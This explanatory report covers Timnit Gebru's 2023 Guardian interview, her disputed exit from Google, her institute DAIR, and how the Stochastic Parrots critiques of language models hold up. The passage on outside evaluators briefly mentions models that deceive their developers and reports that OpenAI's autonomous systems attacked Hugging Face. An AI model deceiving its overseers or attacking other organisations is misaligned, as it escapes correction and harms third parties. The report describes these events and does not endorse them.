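# Timnit Gebru's 2023 Guardian interview on leaving Google and the harms of AI

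## What is the interview, and who is Timnit Gebru?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist, born in Ethiopia to an Eritrean family, who helped to lead Google's research on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and has since become one of the industry's best-known critics. On 22 May 2023 the British newspaper The Guardian published John Harris's long interview with her, *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’*. She spoke to him by video from Kigali, Rwanda, shortly before an international AI conference. ChatGPT had been open to the public for about six months, and politicians and company heads were arguing publicly about how much restraint the technology needed.

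The interview carries Harris's byline, though some readers may expect Zoë Corbyn's. Searches have turned up no interview of Gebru by Corbyn. An excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft's Kate Crawford* shows that Corbyn did interview Crawford, a researcher and another critic of the industry, for The Guardian.

Gebru tells Harris that AI "feels like a gold rush", then corrects herself and says that it is one, and that many of the people profiting are not those in the midst of it. She adds that humans decide whether any of this should happen, and should remember that they can. She then discusses the academic paper on large language models that led to her exit from Google in late 2020, in which she and her co-authors warned that such programs absorb the prejudices of the text they learn from. She concludes from the episode that companies will not regulate themselves without outside pressure. She also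 talks about fleeing war as a teenager, the racism and harassment she says she met in the technology business, and DAIR, the research institute she founded after Google. In response to the fear that AI may one day think for itself and threaten humanity, she says that AI "is not magic". She thinks such talk "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", which lets the builders avoid responsibility and draws attention away from harms they are already causing. She ends with the hope that things may change if enough people do small things and organise. Most of her remarks on money, regulation and extinction also appear in Pringle (2023), *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, which the business magazine Fortune ran the same day.

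### The terms she uses

A large language model is a program that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks after being trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Given the words "the capital of Rwanda is", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. During training, a computer compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next in the text, then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished program writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and predicting again from the longer text. Companies usually then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

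Gebru gave much the same explanation to Julia Angwin, a journalist at the news site The Markup, and added that these models often work behind other products, such as Google's ranking of search queries and its automatic translation. If she is right that the models pick up prejudices, the effects can reach people who have never used a chatbot.

Training data is the text or other material from which a model learns its patterns, which nobody writes in by hand. Whatever is common in the data becomes likely in the output, so the choice of data shapes the model's behaviour, even in ways its builders didn't intend.

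Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how a system treats or portrays groups of people, to the disadvantage of some. Pringle recalls that in 2015 Google apologised because its photo app had labelled a picture of a Black couple "gorillas". The error was grotesque, but it cannot by itself show whether the app failed more often with Black people than with white people. To establish a systematic difference, someone has to count the mistakes for each group and compare them.

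An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Many serious harms fall outside that definition, such as a hiring program that rejects thousands of qualified women. Gebru complains that the remote danger gets the attention that these present harms need.

### From Apple to Google

Gebru was born in Addis Ababa in 1983. She fled at 15, during the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, spent a short time in Ireland, and then received asylum in the United States, where she finished school near Boston. She entered Stanford University in 2001 and studied electrical engineering. While still a student she interned at Apple, and she stayed on as an engineer, working first on audio circuits and later on signal processing for the first iPad. There she became more interested in computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with recognising what is in an image.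 She has since said that she simply found the problem interesting and did not think at the time about its possible uses for surveillance.

In 2013 she joined the Stanford laboratory of Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, and she completed her doctorate in 2017. Her main project there was a kind of work she later distrusted. In *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) tried to work out who lives in a neighbourhood from the cars on its streets. The US government gets such figures from a door-to-door survey that costs about $250 million a year, and the results for small places can be years out of date.

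The team collected 50 million Google Street View images from 200 American cities. One program located 22 million cars in the images, about 8% of all the cars in the country. A second sorted each car into one of 2,657 categories by make, model and year. The researchers used the places in counties whose names begin with A, B or C to train fairly simple statistical formulas that related the mix of cars to census and voting records. They then applied the formulas to 165 cities in the remaining counties and compared the estimates with the official figures.

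On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation between estimate and survey was 0.82 for household income, 0.81 for the Black share of the population, and 0.54 for the share of people who had not finished high school. For the 2008 presidential vote, the correlation was 0.73 across cities and 0.57 across precincts, which hold about a thousand people each. If a 15-minute drive through a city turns up more sedans than pickup trucks, there is an 88% chance that the city voted Democratic. If it turns up more pickups, there is an 82% chance that the city voted Republican. These findings apply to areas, so they don't show how a particular pickup owner votes.

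A companion paper, *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017), covers income, crime rates and pollution, and presents the method as a cheap, nearly immediate supplement to surveys. Gebru and her colleagues were similarly hopeful about its value to policymakers. They warned that public data should not be used to compromise people's reasonable expectations of privacy, but only in a sentence or two near the end of the main text. Her later criticism of the field is partly a criticism of things she knew how to build. In an interview that Fortune (2022) carried, she emphasized the dangers, complaining that governments were increasingly using face recognition and automated surveillance even though the harms had become better known, and that the chief use was to keep people out at borders.

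She moved to Microsoft in 2017 as a postdoctoral researcher in a group that studied fairness and accountability in AI. She and Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found that the programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Their study, *Gender Shades* (2018), counted errors separately for each group, as a claim of algorithmic bias requires, and made both researchers well known.

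Google hired Gebru in 2018 to help keep racism and other inequalities out of its AI products, according to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI’s Problems*. She co-led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, recruited prominent researchers of colour and published on bias and ethical risks. She also began to complain internally about racism and sexism. Her time there ended in December 2020 in a dispute over the language-model paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

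### Why she connects the workplace with the product

The accounts of discrimination in the interview support Gebru's argument that an industry that treats certain people badly, or hardly employs them, will build products that serve them badly too. She made this connection before she joined Google. As a doctoral student, she drafted an article, never published, that discussed her own experiences with the police and with drunken men at conferences alongside a journalistic investigation of bias in software that American authorities used to predict crime. Among 8,500 people at the field's main conference in 2016, she counted five Black men and no Black women besides herself. She later founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers, with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe.

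Gebru gave an example in a talk at Stanford, reported by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Two weeks before she left Google, she had hired a colleague from Morocco. He tried to interest people in how his government used social media to harass journalists and other citizens. He told them about friends in prison, but nothing changed. Gebru's point was that if a company decides it does not care about Morocco, Moroccans have no way of influencing it.

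That is a reasonable explanation of why a firm might overlook a harm or be slow to act on it, but it does not show that any particular product is biased, which only tests of the product can do. A more varied staff would not necessarily remove the prejudices a language model had learned from the web, although they might notice them earlier. In the Moroccan case, somebody had noticed the problem but lacked the power to get anything done. Gebru's later work has been at least as much about power as about representation.

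### Her position now

Gebru is the executive director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Scientific American also lists her as treasurer of AddisCoder, a charity that teaches programming to Ethiopian secondary-school students.

On 30 September 2026, Gebru became one of four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, which journalists often call the "alternative Nobel", though it has no connection with the Nobel Prizes. The other three were a Pakistani human rights lawyer, a Georgian legal association and a network of women farmers in southern Africa. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". The Swedish-German philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull created the prize in 1980, and the 2026 winners came from 200 nominations in 72 countries,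 according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The foundation rewards work towards a more just and peaceful world, so the award is a fair measure of Gebru's standing among people who share that aim, but it has little bearing on whether her technical claims are correct.

Her views have not softened since 2023. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast the day after the award, she again called warnings of extinction overblown. She said the real development was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they work in its favor.

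She has also written a book, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, which is not out yet. Simon & Schuster's *Deep Unlearning* page lists the American edition for 16 February 2027, and Verso's *Deep Unlearning* page lists the British edition for 2 March 2027. Both publishers describe it as part life story and part manifesto. It is evidently the book that Publishers Weekly's *One Signal Heeds Gebru’s AI Clarion Call* (2024) announced as *The View from Somewhere*, due in autumn 2026. One Signal is the Simon & Schuster imprint publishing it. Until the book appears, the Guardian interview is one of the handier places to find her life and her argument together.

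### How far a profile can be trusted

The profile is mostly Gebru's account of herself. Harris asked the questions and chose what to print, and Google replied in writing to some of the points. Readers do not see the whole conversation or hear from the colleagues and managers mentioned in it.

Gebru is the best source for what she believes and a good one for what people said to her directly. She is a weaker source for why Google's managers acted as they did. For example, she told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that people at Google had doubts about making her a manager, and that one question was whether she knew she could be fired for things. She said her own manager, Samy Bengio, had to pass this question on and was not asking it on his own behalf. The reader therefore has Gebru's memory of Bengio's report of what unnamed people thought. It may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company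 can tell from the interview alone.

The presentation also favors her. The full headline refers to "her sacking by Google", although the two sides dispute whether Google sacked her. The introductory line under it says that she lost her job after "pointing out the inequalities built into AI", which presents the cause as settled. A company's written reply deserves no more automatic trust than she does, since it comes from people whose job is to protect the company.

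Other sources that repeat Gebru's account support it less than it might seem. Pringle took the quotations from The Guardian, so her article doesn't independently confirm them, and Simon & Schuster, which states without qualification that Google fired Gebru for raising the alarm about bias, is selling her book. Gebru has told a broadly consistent story since 2020, which is stronger evidence that she is sincere than that she is right about other people's motives. Her claims about language models don't depend on her word, because other researchers can test the models. The harassment she describes is much harder for an outsider to check. The dispute over how she left Google is easier to check than the harassment but harder than the claims about models, because much of it took place by email.

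## How did Gebru leave Google, and what did she set up afterwards?

Senior people at Google knew about the paper that ended Gebru's career there well before anyone objected to it. In September 2020 she asked Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Simonite (2021) reported in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru told Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, about the draft that autumn, and that Dean said he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an executive on an internal review council, who asked for a copy.

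Bender was the first listed author of the paper, which Harris credits in The Guardian (2023) to Gebru, Mitchell and "two colleagues". Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of her Google team, so seven people worked on it. Only four names appear on the published version, which may explain Harris's number. The correction matters because Google could give orders to its own staff but not to Bender or her student. If the Google authors had taken their names off, the paper could still have come out, but with no sign that Google's own experts had helped write it.

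### Two weeks in November

Google reviews its researchers' papers before they go to a conference. Dean wrote in an email to staff that the authors had shared this one a day before the deadline, although the company requires two weeks, and had then submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, printed his email in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote in her own email, which Platformer also printed, that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. She said she had warned the public relations and policy staff before starting work, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates.

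Both accounts can be true, since an author can consult widely and still file the form late. It is less clear that Google usually enforced the rule. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, said the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then choose when and against whom to enforce them.

On Thursday 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice and told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the 27th, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia, who was the boss of Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, gave him a document listing the paper's faults but told him only to read it aloud to Gebru, which he did on Thanksgiving. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document proposed no specific edits. Its unnamed writers complained that the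 paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they claimed that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

Gebru sent a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. On Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had carried out the order. The next day, 1 December, Gebru wrote two emails. In the first, as Simonite describes it, she offered Kacholia a deal in which she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team would not suffer too much.

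She sent the second email to an internal list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and their allies. She advised them to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody held the leadership to account. She wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year and 39% of Bengio's, though he had no incentive to hire them. She also described the order to retract the paper and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Harris mentions "a number of emails" to women colleagues, but Simonite and Platformer describe only this one.

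The following night, while Gebru was on a road trip in Austin, Texas, one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia refused the conditions and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She justified this by saying that parts of Gebru's email to the women's list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru announced on Twitter that Kacholia had told Gebru's staff she had accepted the resignation. Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) quotes Gebru's post, in which she added, "I hadn't resigned."

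### Did she resign?

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that if Google did not meet them she would leave and "work on an end date". Vice reported almost the same thing from her side, that if Google refused, they would negotiate a date. The whole case for calling it a resignation is that she wrote that she would go if Google refused, and it did. That case has some force, because an employer does not have to give in to an ultimatum or disregard it.

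But offering to leave later, on a date still to be agreed, is different from leaving. Suppose an accountant tells her boss that without a raise she will leave in the spring, after training a successor. The boss refuses and deactivates her pass that evening. Most people would say that she had threatened to resign and he had dismissed her. Kacholia's message closely fits this description. She acknowledged that Gebru's email implied a later date, but chose an earlier one and justified it by citing a different email, in which Gebru had not offered to resign.

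"Fired" is therefore the better word for what happened on 2 December, even though Gebru had said she was prepared to leave. Legally, Google may not have needed a resignation, because most private-sector jobs in California are "at will", meaning either side may end them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The exact wording of Gebru's email to Kacholia could also matter to a lawyer, but the public knows it mainly from paraphrases.

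### Why did Google do it?

Dean's stated objection was that the paper ignored relevant research. He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models without covering later work on making them more efficient, and raised concerns about bias without covering recent work on reducing it. Gebru replied in MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that its authors had sought comments from people who built such models and from people likely to disagree with the paper. Dean may have been right about particular omissions, but authors normally deal with missing references by adding them, and Gebru had asked what to add. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

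Some Google employees suspected a commercial motive. One told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. The best evidence for this is another paper on language models, which Google staff published after Gebru left. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had changed the paper to play down the problems it reported and to remove references to Google's own technology. Since Gebru was no longer there, this suggests a wider habit of protecting products rather than a reaction to her.

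Other explanations are possible. Some insiders thought that rival teams working on responsible AI resented the paper as an intrusion. Gebru also had a long record of confronting managers about sexism and racism, and one researcher called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". Google said managers had withheld their written feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. Two weeks later, Gebru said she doubted the outcome was just about the paper. Simonite could not establish who decided to suppress the paper, or why her resistance led to such a sudden exit. The published emails do not resolve either question, because the people who made the decision did not give their reasons in them.

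### The aftermath

By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition condemning the dismissal as censorship and retaliation. In a separate case, the US labor board had already accused Google of using firings and intimidation to suppress workplace activism (Fortune, 2020).

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised in a company-wide memo and accepted responsibility for restoring trust. He also mentioned "de-escalation strategies". Gebru told VentureBeat that the memo was "dehumanizing" and played to the stereotype of the angry Black woman. Her former team wrote to Pichai asking him to reinstate her and move Kacholia elsewhere.

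Mitchell wrote a program to search her company email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, accusing her of removing confidential business documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Bengio left Google for Apple after 14 years.

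Google then put its responsible-AI teams under Croak. Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity", and announced that top executives' performance reviews would take account of progress on diversity. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's goals. Gebru had asked for a more transparent review, but a Google source said that work on sensitive or commercial topics would in future need more input from lawyers and product teams.

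### Can companies regulate themselves?

Gebru tells Harris that "we need regulation and we need something better than just a profit motive", because she thinks companies will not restrain themselves. She held much the same view before she lost her job, though the dismissal hardened it. In the email to the women's list, she had urged her colleagues to think about outside pressure, and gave the example of Black members of Congress who, she believed, had got technology firms to publish their diversity figures.

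Gebru's dispute with Google does not show that self-regulation always fails, and it partly worked at other times in her career. With her team's help, Google restricted a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold more general ones. *Gender Shades* embarrassed Microsoft, her employer at the time, but her laboratory there put the newspaper coverage on its home page. In both cases, the company could still have refused. To address this, Gebru proposed in 2020 legal protection for whistleblowers and workers, more independent research, and government oversight. She did not conclude that companies should employ no ethics researchers, but she warned that without such protection those researchers risked serving as a "fig leaf".

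Her argument now has a new test, because two leading AI companies have begun giving outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk team, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

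The first results show how much that power matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be a sound reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

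OpenAI announced a narrower scheme with four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask them to redact what they publish and to delay publication. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory and one of the four, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks on site. They may see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Transluce takes no payment, can report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

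Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo Research, another of the four, may not publish what employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

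This is a real improvement on what Gebru faced in 2020, when anonymous critics could stop a paper and she could not have a copy of their objections. Evaluators can now tell the public when a redaction has weakened their case, and the company they criticise does not employ them. But each company still chooses which evaluators to admit and how much to show them. The published plans also concentrate on dangers such as models that deceive their developers, and do not cover discrimination or the treatment of workers, the subjects Gebru cares about most.

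The schemes are also hard to call purely voluntary. No law required them, but Altman made his promise after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after Anthropic made a similar commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic have also pointed to an accord with the White House. This supports a moderate version of Gebru's claim, that companies do restrain themselves, but mostly under outside pressure.

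Employees of AI companies also remain vulnerable to dismissal. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, including people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company alleged a breach of trust, while the researchers warned that their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns. As with Gebru, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

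### DAIR

After Google, Gebru wanted researchers to have somewhere to work other than a technology company or a project paid for by the military. She opened DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her dismissal, and modelled it on her Google team and on Black in AI. She thinks meaningful ethics work includes the freedom to question whether a system should exist, and gives the people most affected a say from the start. "Distributed" in the name means staff can stay in their own communities instead of moving to a technology hub.

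She told Harris that DAIR had people in the United States, the European Union and Africa, including engineers, social scientists, refugee advocates and labour organisers. One of its fellows used to deliver parcels for Amazon. Alex Hanna, a sociologist from Gebru's old team at Google, became director of research in February 2022, two months after the launch.

One early project resembles Gebru's work with Street View but addresses a different question. Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a South African township, used satellite images to trace the legacy of apartheid, under which the government forced Black people into separate and poorer areas. Official statistics class both townships and wealthy suburbs as formal housing, which hides the difference between them. Sefala and her colleagues labelled the two separately so that a program could learn to tell them apart and researchers could track how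 each changed over time.

DAIR's best-known work on labour is the Data Workers' Inquiry, which it launched with German research institutions in July 2024. Data workers are paid to label, rate or filter the material used to train or police AI systems. Companies often hire them through contractors or online platforms, so users of the finished product rarely hear of them. The sociologist Milagros Miceli led the project. Its method goes back to a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote in 1880 for French workers about their conditions. Fifteen data workers, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, acted as the researchers. They chose their questions, drew on their own and their colleagues' experience, and decided how to present the results, which include written reports, podcasts and films.

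Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in Nairobi. She and her former colleagues described a steady stream of violent images, poor psychological support, and workers who turned to drugs to cope. Mophat Okinyi, also in Kenya, examined the closure of the Kenyan operation of Remotasks, a platform that paid people to label data. People who had relied on it lost their income with little warning.

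Measuring how common these conditions are would take a survey, because there were only fifteen inquiries and the participants were not a random sample. The inquiries' strength is that workers who have signed confidentiality agreements, or who fear losing their contracts, may tell a colleague what they would not tell an academic or a company's auditor. The inquiry is good evidence that the "exploitation" Gebru describes to Harris exists, and of the forms it takes.

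DAIR started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, a charity that promotes diversity in technology. None of them sells AI, so none has a product to protect when DAIR publishes. But they have their own causes, and DAIR has to keep persuading them to renew its grants. The sums are also tiny by the industry's standards, and Gebru jokes to Harris that DAIR will never get "a quadrillion dollars". Being independent also means that DAIR has to study most systems from the outside, though it can publish whatever it finds without asking a company's permission. METR's staff can look inside Anthropic, but they then have to leave out much of what they saw.

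## How well do her criticisms of large language models hold up?

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that Google told Gebru to withdraw, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) use other people's research, with no experiments of their own, to question the race to build ever larger language models. They argue that the models consume a great deal of energy and money, and that the people harmed by this are rarely the ones who benefit. They also argue that text from the web overrepresents socially dominant groups, whose outlook they call the hegemonic viewpoint, and that the filters used to clean the text remove still more of what minorities write. In their view, the collections have grown too large for anyone to document, and the output reads so well that people mistakenly think the models understand it.

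Any of these claims could be right while the others are wrong. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, suggests that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" should have been at least two papers, one raising valid ethical concerns and another claiming that language models are stochastic parrots, which Gyges rejects. Harris's summary of the paper in The Guardian is nearly all about bias, and energy does not come up in the interview.

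### Whose words the models learn

A huge collection of text isn't necessarily a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered the training data for its 2019 model GPT-2 by following links that people had posted on the discussion site Reddit. The paper cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. It also cites surveys in which women and girls made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Gebru repeated the point to Democracy Now! in August 2026, calling Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male".

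These figures describe the writers, not what they wrote, and a male editor can write a fair article about a woman. But a model can amplify a skew in the text itself. If, hypothetically, 90% of the training sentences about doctors used "he", a model that picks words in proportion to their frequency would produce "he" about 90% of the time. A model that always picks the most likely word would produce "he" every time, even though a tenth of the examples were about women.

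Filters can add to the skew. To build one widely used collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, engineers discarded every web page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and some are words gay people use about themselves, so the filter also removes pages written by and for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group writes 100 of 1,000 documents, and a filter removes 30% of its documents but 5% of everyone else's. The group keeps 70 documents and the others keep 855, so its share falls from 10% to about 7.6%.

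Bender and colleagues inferred this effect from the word list without measuring it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues measured it later in 2021, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, using a program that estimates a text's dialect. They found that the word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against about 6% of those in white-aligned English. At the rates for African American and white-aligned English, the group in the invented example would end up with 6.4% of the documents. Bender and colleagues were right about this collection, but it is harder to say whether they are right about the data behind today's leading models, because the models' makers seldom publish their filters.

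### What further training corrects

Companies now train their models to avoid the offensive and prejudiced answers that the models of 2020, without such training, readily produced. Two studies from 2025 show how well this training works.

In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues borrowed a method that psychologists use to look for prejudices people do not admit to. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to put one of two names, typical of different groups, beside each word. In a second test, the model had to decide between two people, for example which of them should do which task. They tested eight models, all trained to behave well, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models did well when questions raised prejudice directly, but showed widespread stereotypes in the indirect tests. The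 results of the second test are more worrying, because putting a woman's name beside a word like "home" harms nobody by itself.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues tested models on hiring, which is closer to real life. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' apparent race and sex at random, so any consistent gap in the scores had to come from the model. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. With a cut-off score for hiring, these gaps changed an applicant's chances by one to three percentage points. That effect is small for one applicant, but across a million applications it could change the outcome for 10,000 to 30,000 people.

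The result for Black men fits the paper's warning that models can be more biased against a combination of traits than separate tests of each trait would suggest. The result for women fits less well, because models that simply reproduced the outlook of a web written mostly by men would be expected to favor men. Further training may have shifted the scores in women's favor, though the experiment cannot establish where the preference came from. Both studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. Gebru is right that the models treat groups differently in ways their builders did not intend, but her criticism is weaker if she means that they always favor the dominant group.

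Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli computer scientist who works on language, agreed with most of the paper but thought it took a political side without saying so. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) asks whether an unbiased model should reflect language as people use it or the world as somebody thinks it should be. He points out that a model that had never seen a slur could not recognise an abusive message. A historian studying old prejudices would also want a model that had absorbed them.

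Readers replied beneath Goldberg's essay that the paper lists risks and does not prescribe how every model must behave, and he added a note saying he would have little quarrel with that reading. One reader also raised Bender's point that web text is not a natural sample of how people use language, so a model that copies it faithfully still does not reflect "language as it is". Goldberg's complaint is partly unfair, since the paper calls turning a contested idea such as sexually inappropriate language into a program "necessarily political". But it gives much more space to what Gebru and her co-authors would like to see than to people who would choose differently.

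### Data that nobody has described

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the situation in which a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. It proposes that developers set aside money for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as they can document. Gebru had already helped to write two papers on tools for this, both listed in the show notes to her episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet. One is on "datasheets", which record how and why a dataset was assembled, and the other is on "model cards", which do a similar job for a finished model.

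The paper's own evidence suggests that "too large" is an exaggeration. It cites researchers who examined GPT-2's training data after the fact and found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Dodge's team also examined a finished collection. Nobody can read all of such a collection, but outsiders with access to one can learn a lot about it.

Outsiders usually can't check what large language models are trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored leading developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, and training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. Secrecy has therefore proved a bigger obstacle to checking the data than its size. Gebru now puts more weight on conduct too. In a Scientific American interview, *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana,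 2026), she calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and says researchers neglect transparency and documentation, and test models on material they were trained on.

Goldberg also objected to the paper's subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" He argued that size was the wrong target, because a small model trained on bad data can be just as racist and hard to interpret, and people might conclude that small models were safe. Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that more data doesn't guarantee diversity, not that more data does harm. He is right about bias, but he overlooks the paper's argument that larger datasets are harder to document. Describing a thousand documents well is plainly easier than describing a billion.

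### Energy and money

The paper's most striking environmental figure comes from an earlier study by Emma Strubell and her colleagues. They estimated that one training procedure had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. In that unusual procedure, a computer tries many model designs to find the best one. The paper also cites an estimate that a single training run of BERT, a Google language model, took about as much energy as a flight across America. That run involves no search for a design.

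The estimate of 284 tonnes was far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues put the true amount at 3.2 tonnes, about 1/88 of the estimate. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tried out full-sized models, when it used much smaller ones, and that the equipment was less efficient than Google's. Most of the people who made the correction worked for Google, including Jeff Dean, who had objected to the draft's treatment of efficiency. They were hardly neutral, but they had the company's records, which Strubell did not. Their paper came out only after Gebru's, but it leaves her best-known number with little value.

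The broader concern about AI's energy use has held up better. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. Those figures include non-AI uses such as photo storage and film streaming, but the agency names AI as the main reason for the growth. Bender and colleagues also noted that running a popular model might eventually use far more energy than training it, so the figure for a single training run is a poor guide to the total.

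"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is concerned with fairness at least as much as with how much electricity the models use. It asks whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to suffer the environmental effects of English-language models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. The answer depends partly on how much the models contribute to warming and how many people they come to serve, but measuring electricity use can't settle it. The paper also cites an estimate that raising a standard score for English-to-German translation by a tenth of a point cost about $150,000 in computing. Such costs keep universities and small companies out, and the paper raises the concern that speakers of less profitable languages would lose most.

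Gebru has since gone further. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, introduces her as describing a "devastating environmental toll" from AI data centers that she says are not really necessary. In an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, reprinted by Eastmoney as *“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), she says she would like small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks instead. She welcomed the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of older hardware but noted that it still trains large models on masses of data. She is surely right that small models suit some purposes, and she told Satyanarayana how much she admires Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that builds language-revival tools on a small budget. But a small tool for one language does not replace a general model that writes software and checks contracts. Whether the data centers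 are necessary depends on how much one values those uses.

### What the parrot was supposed to mean

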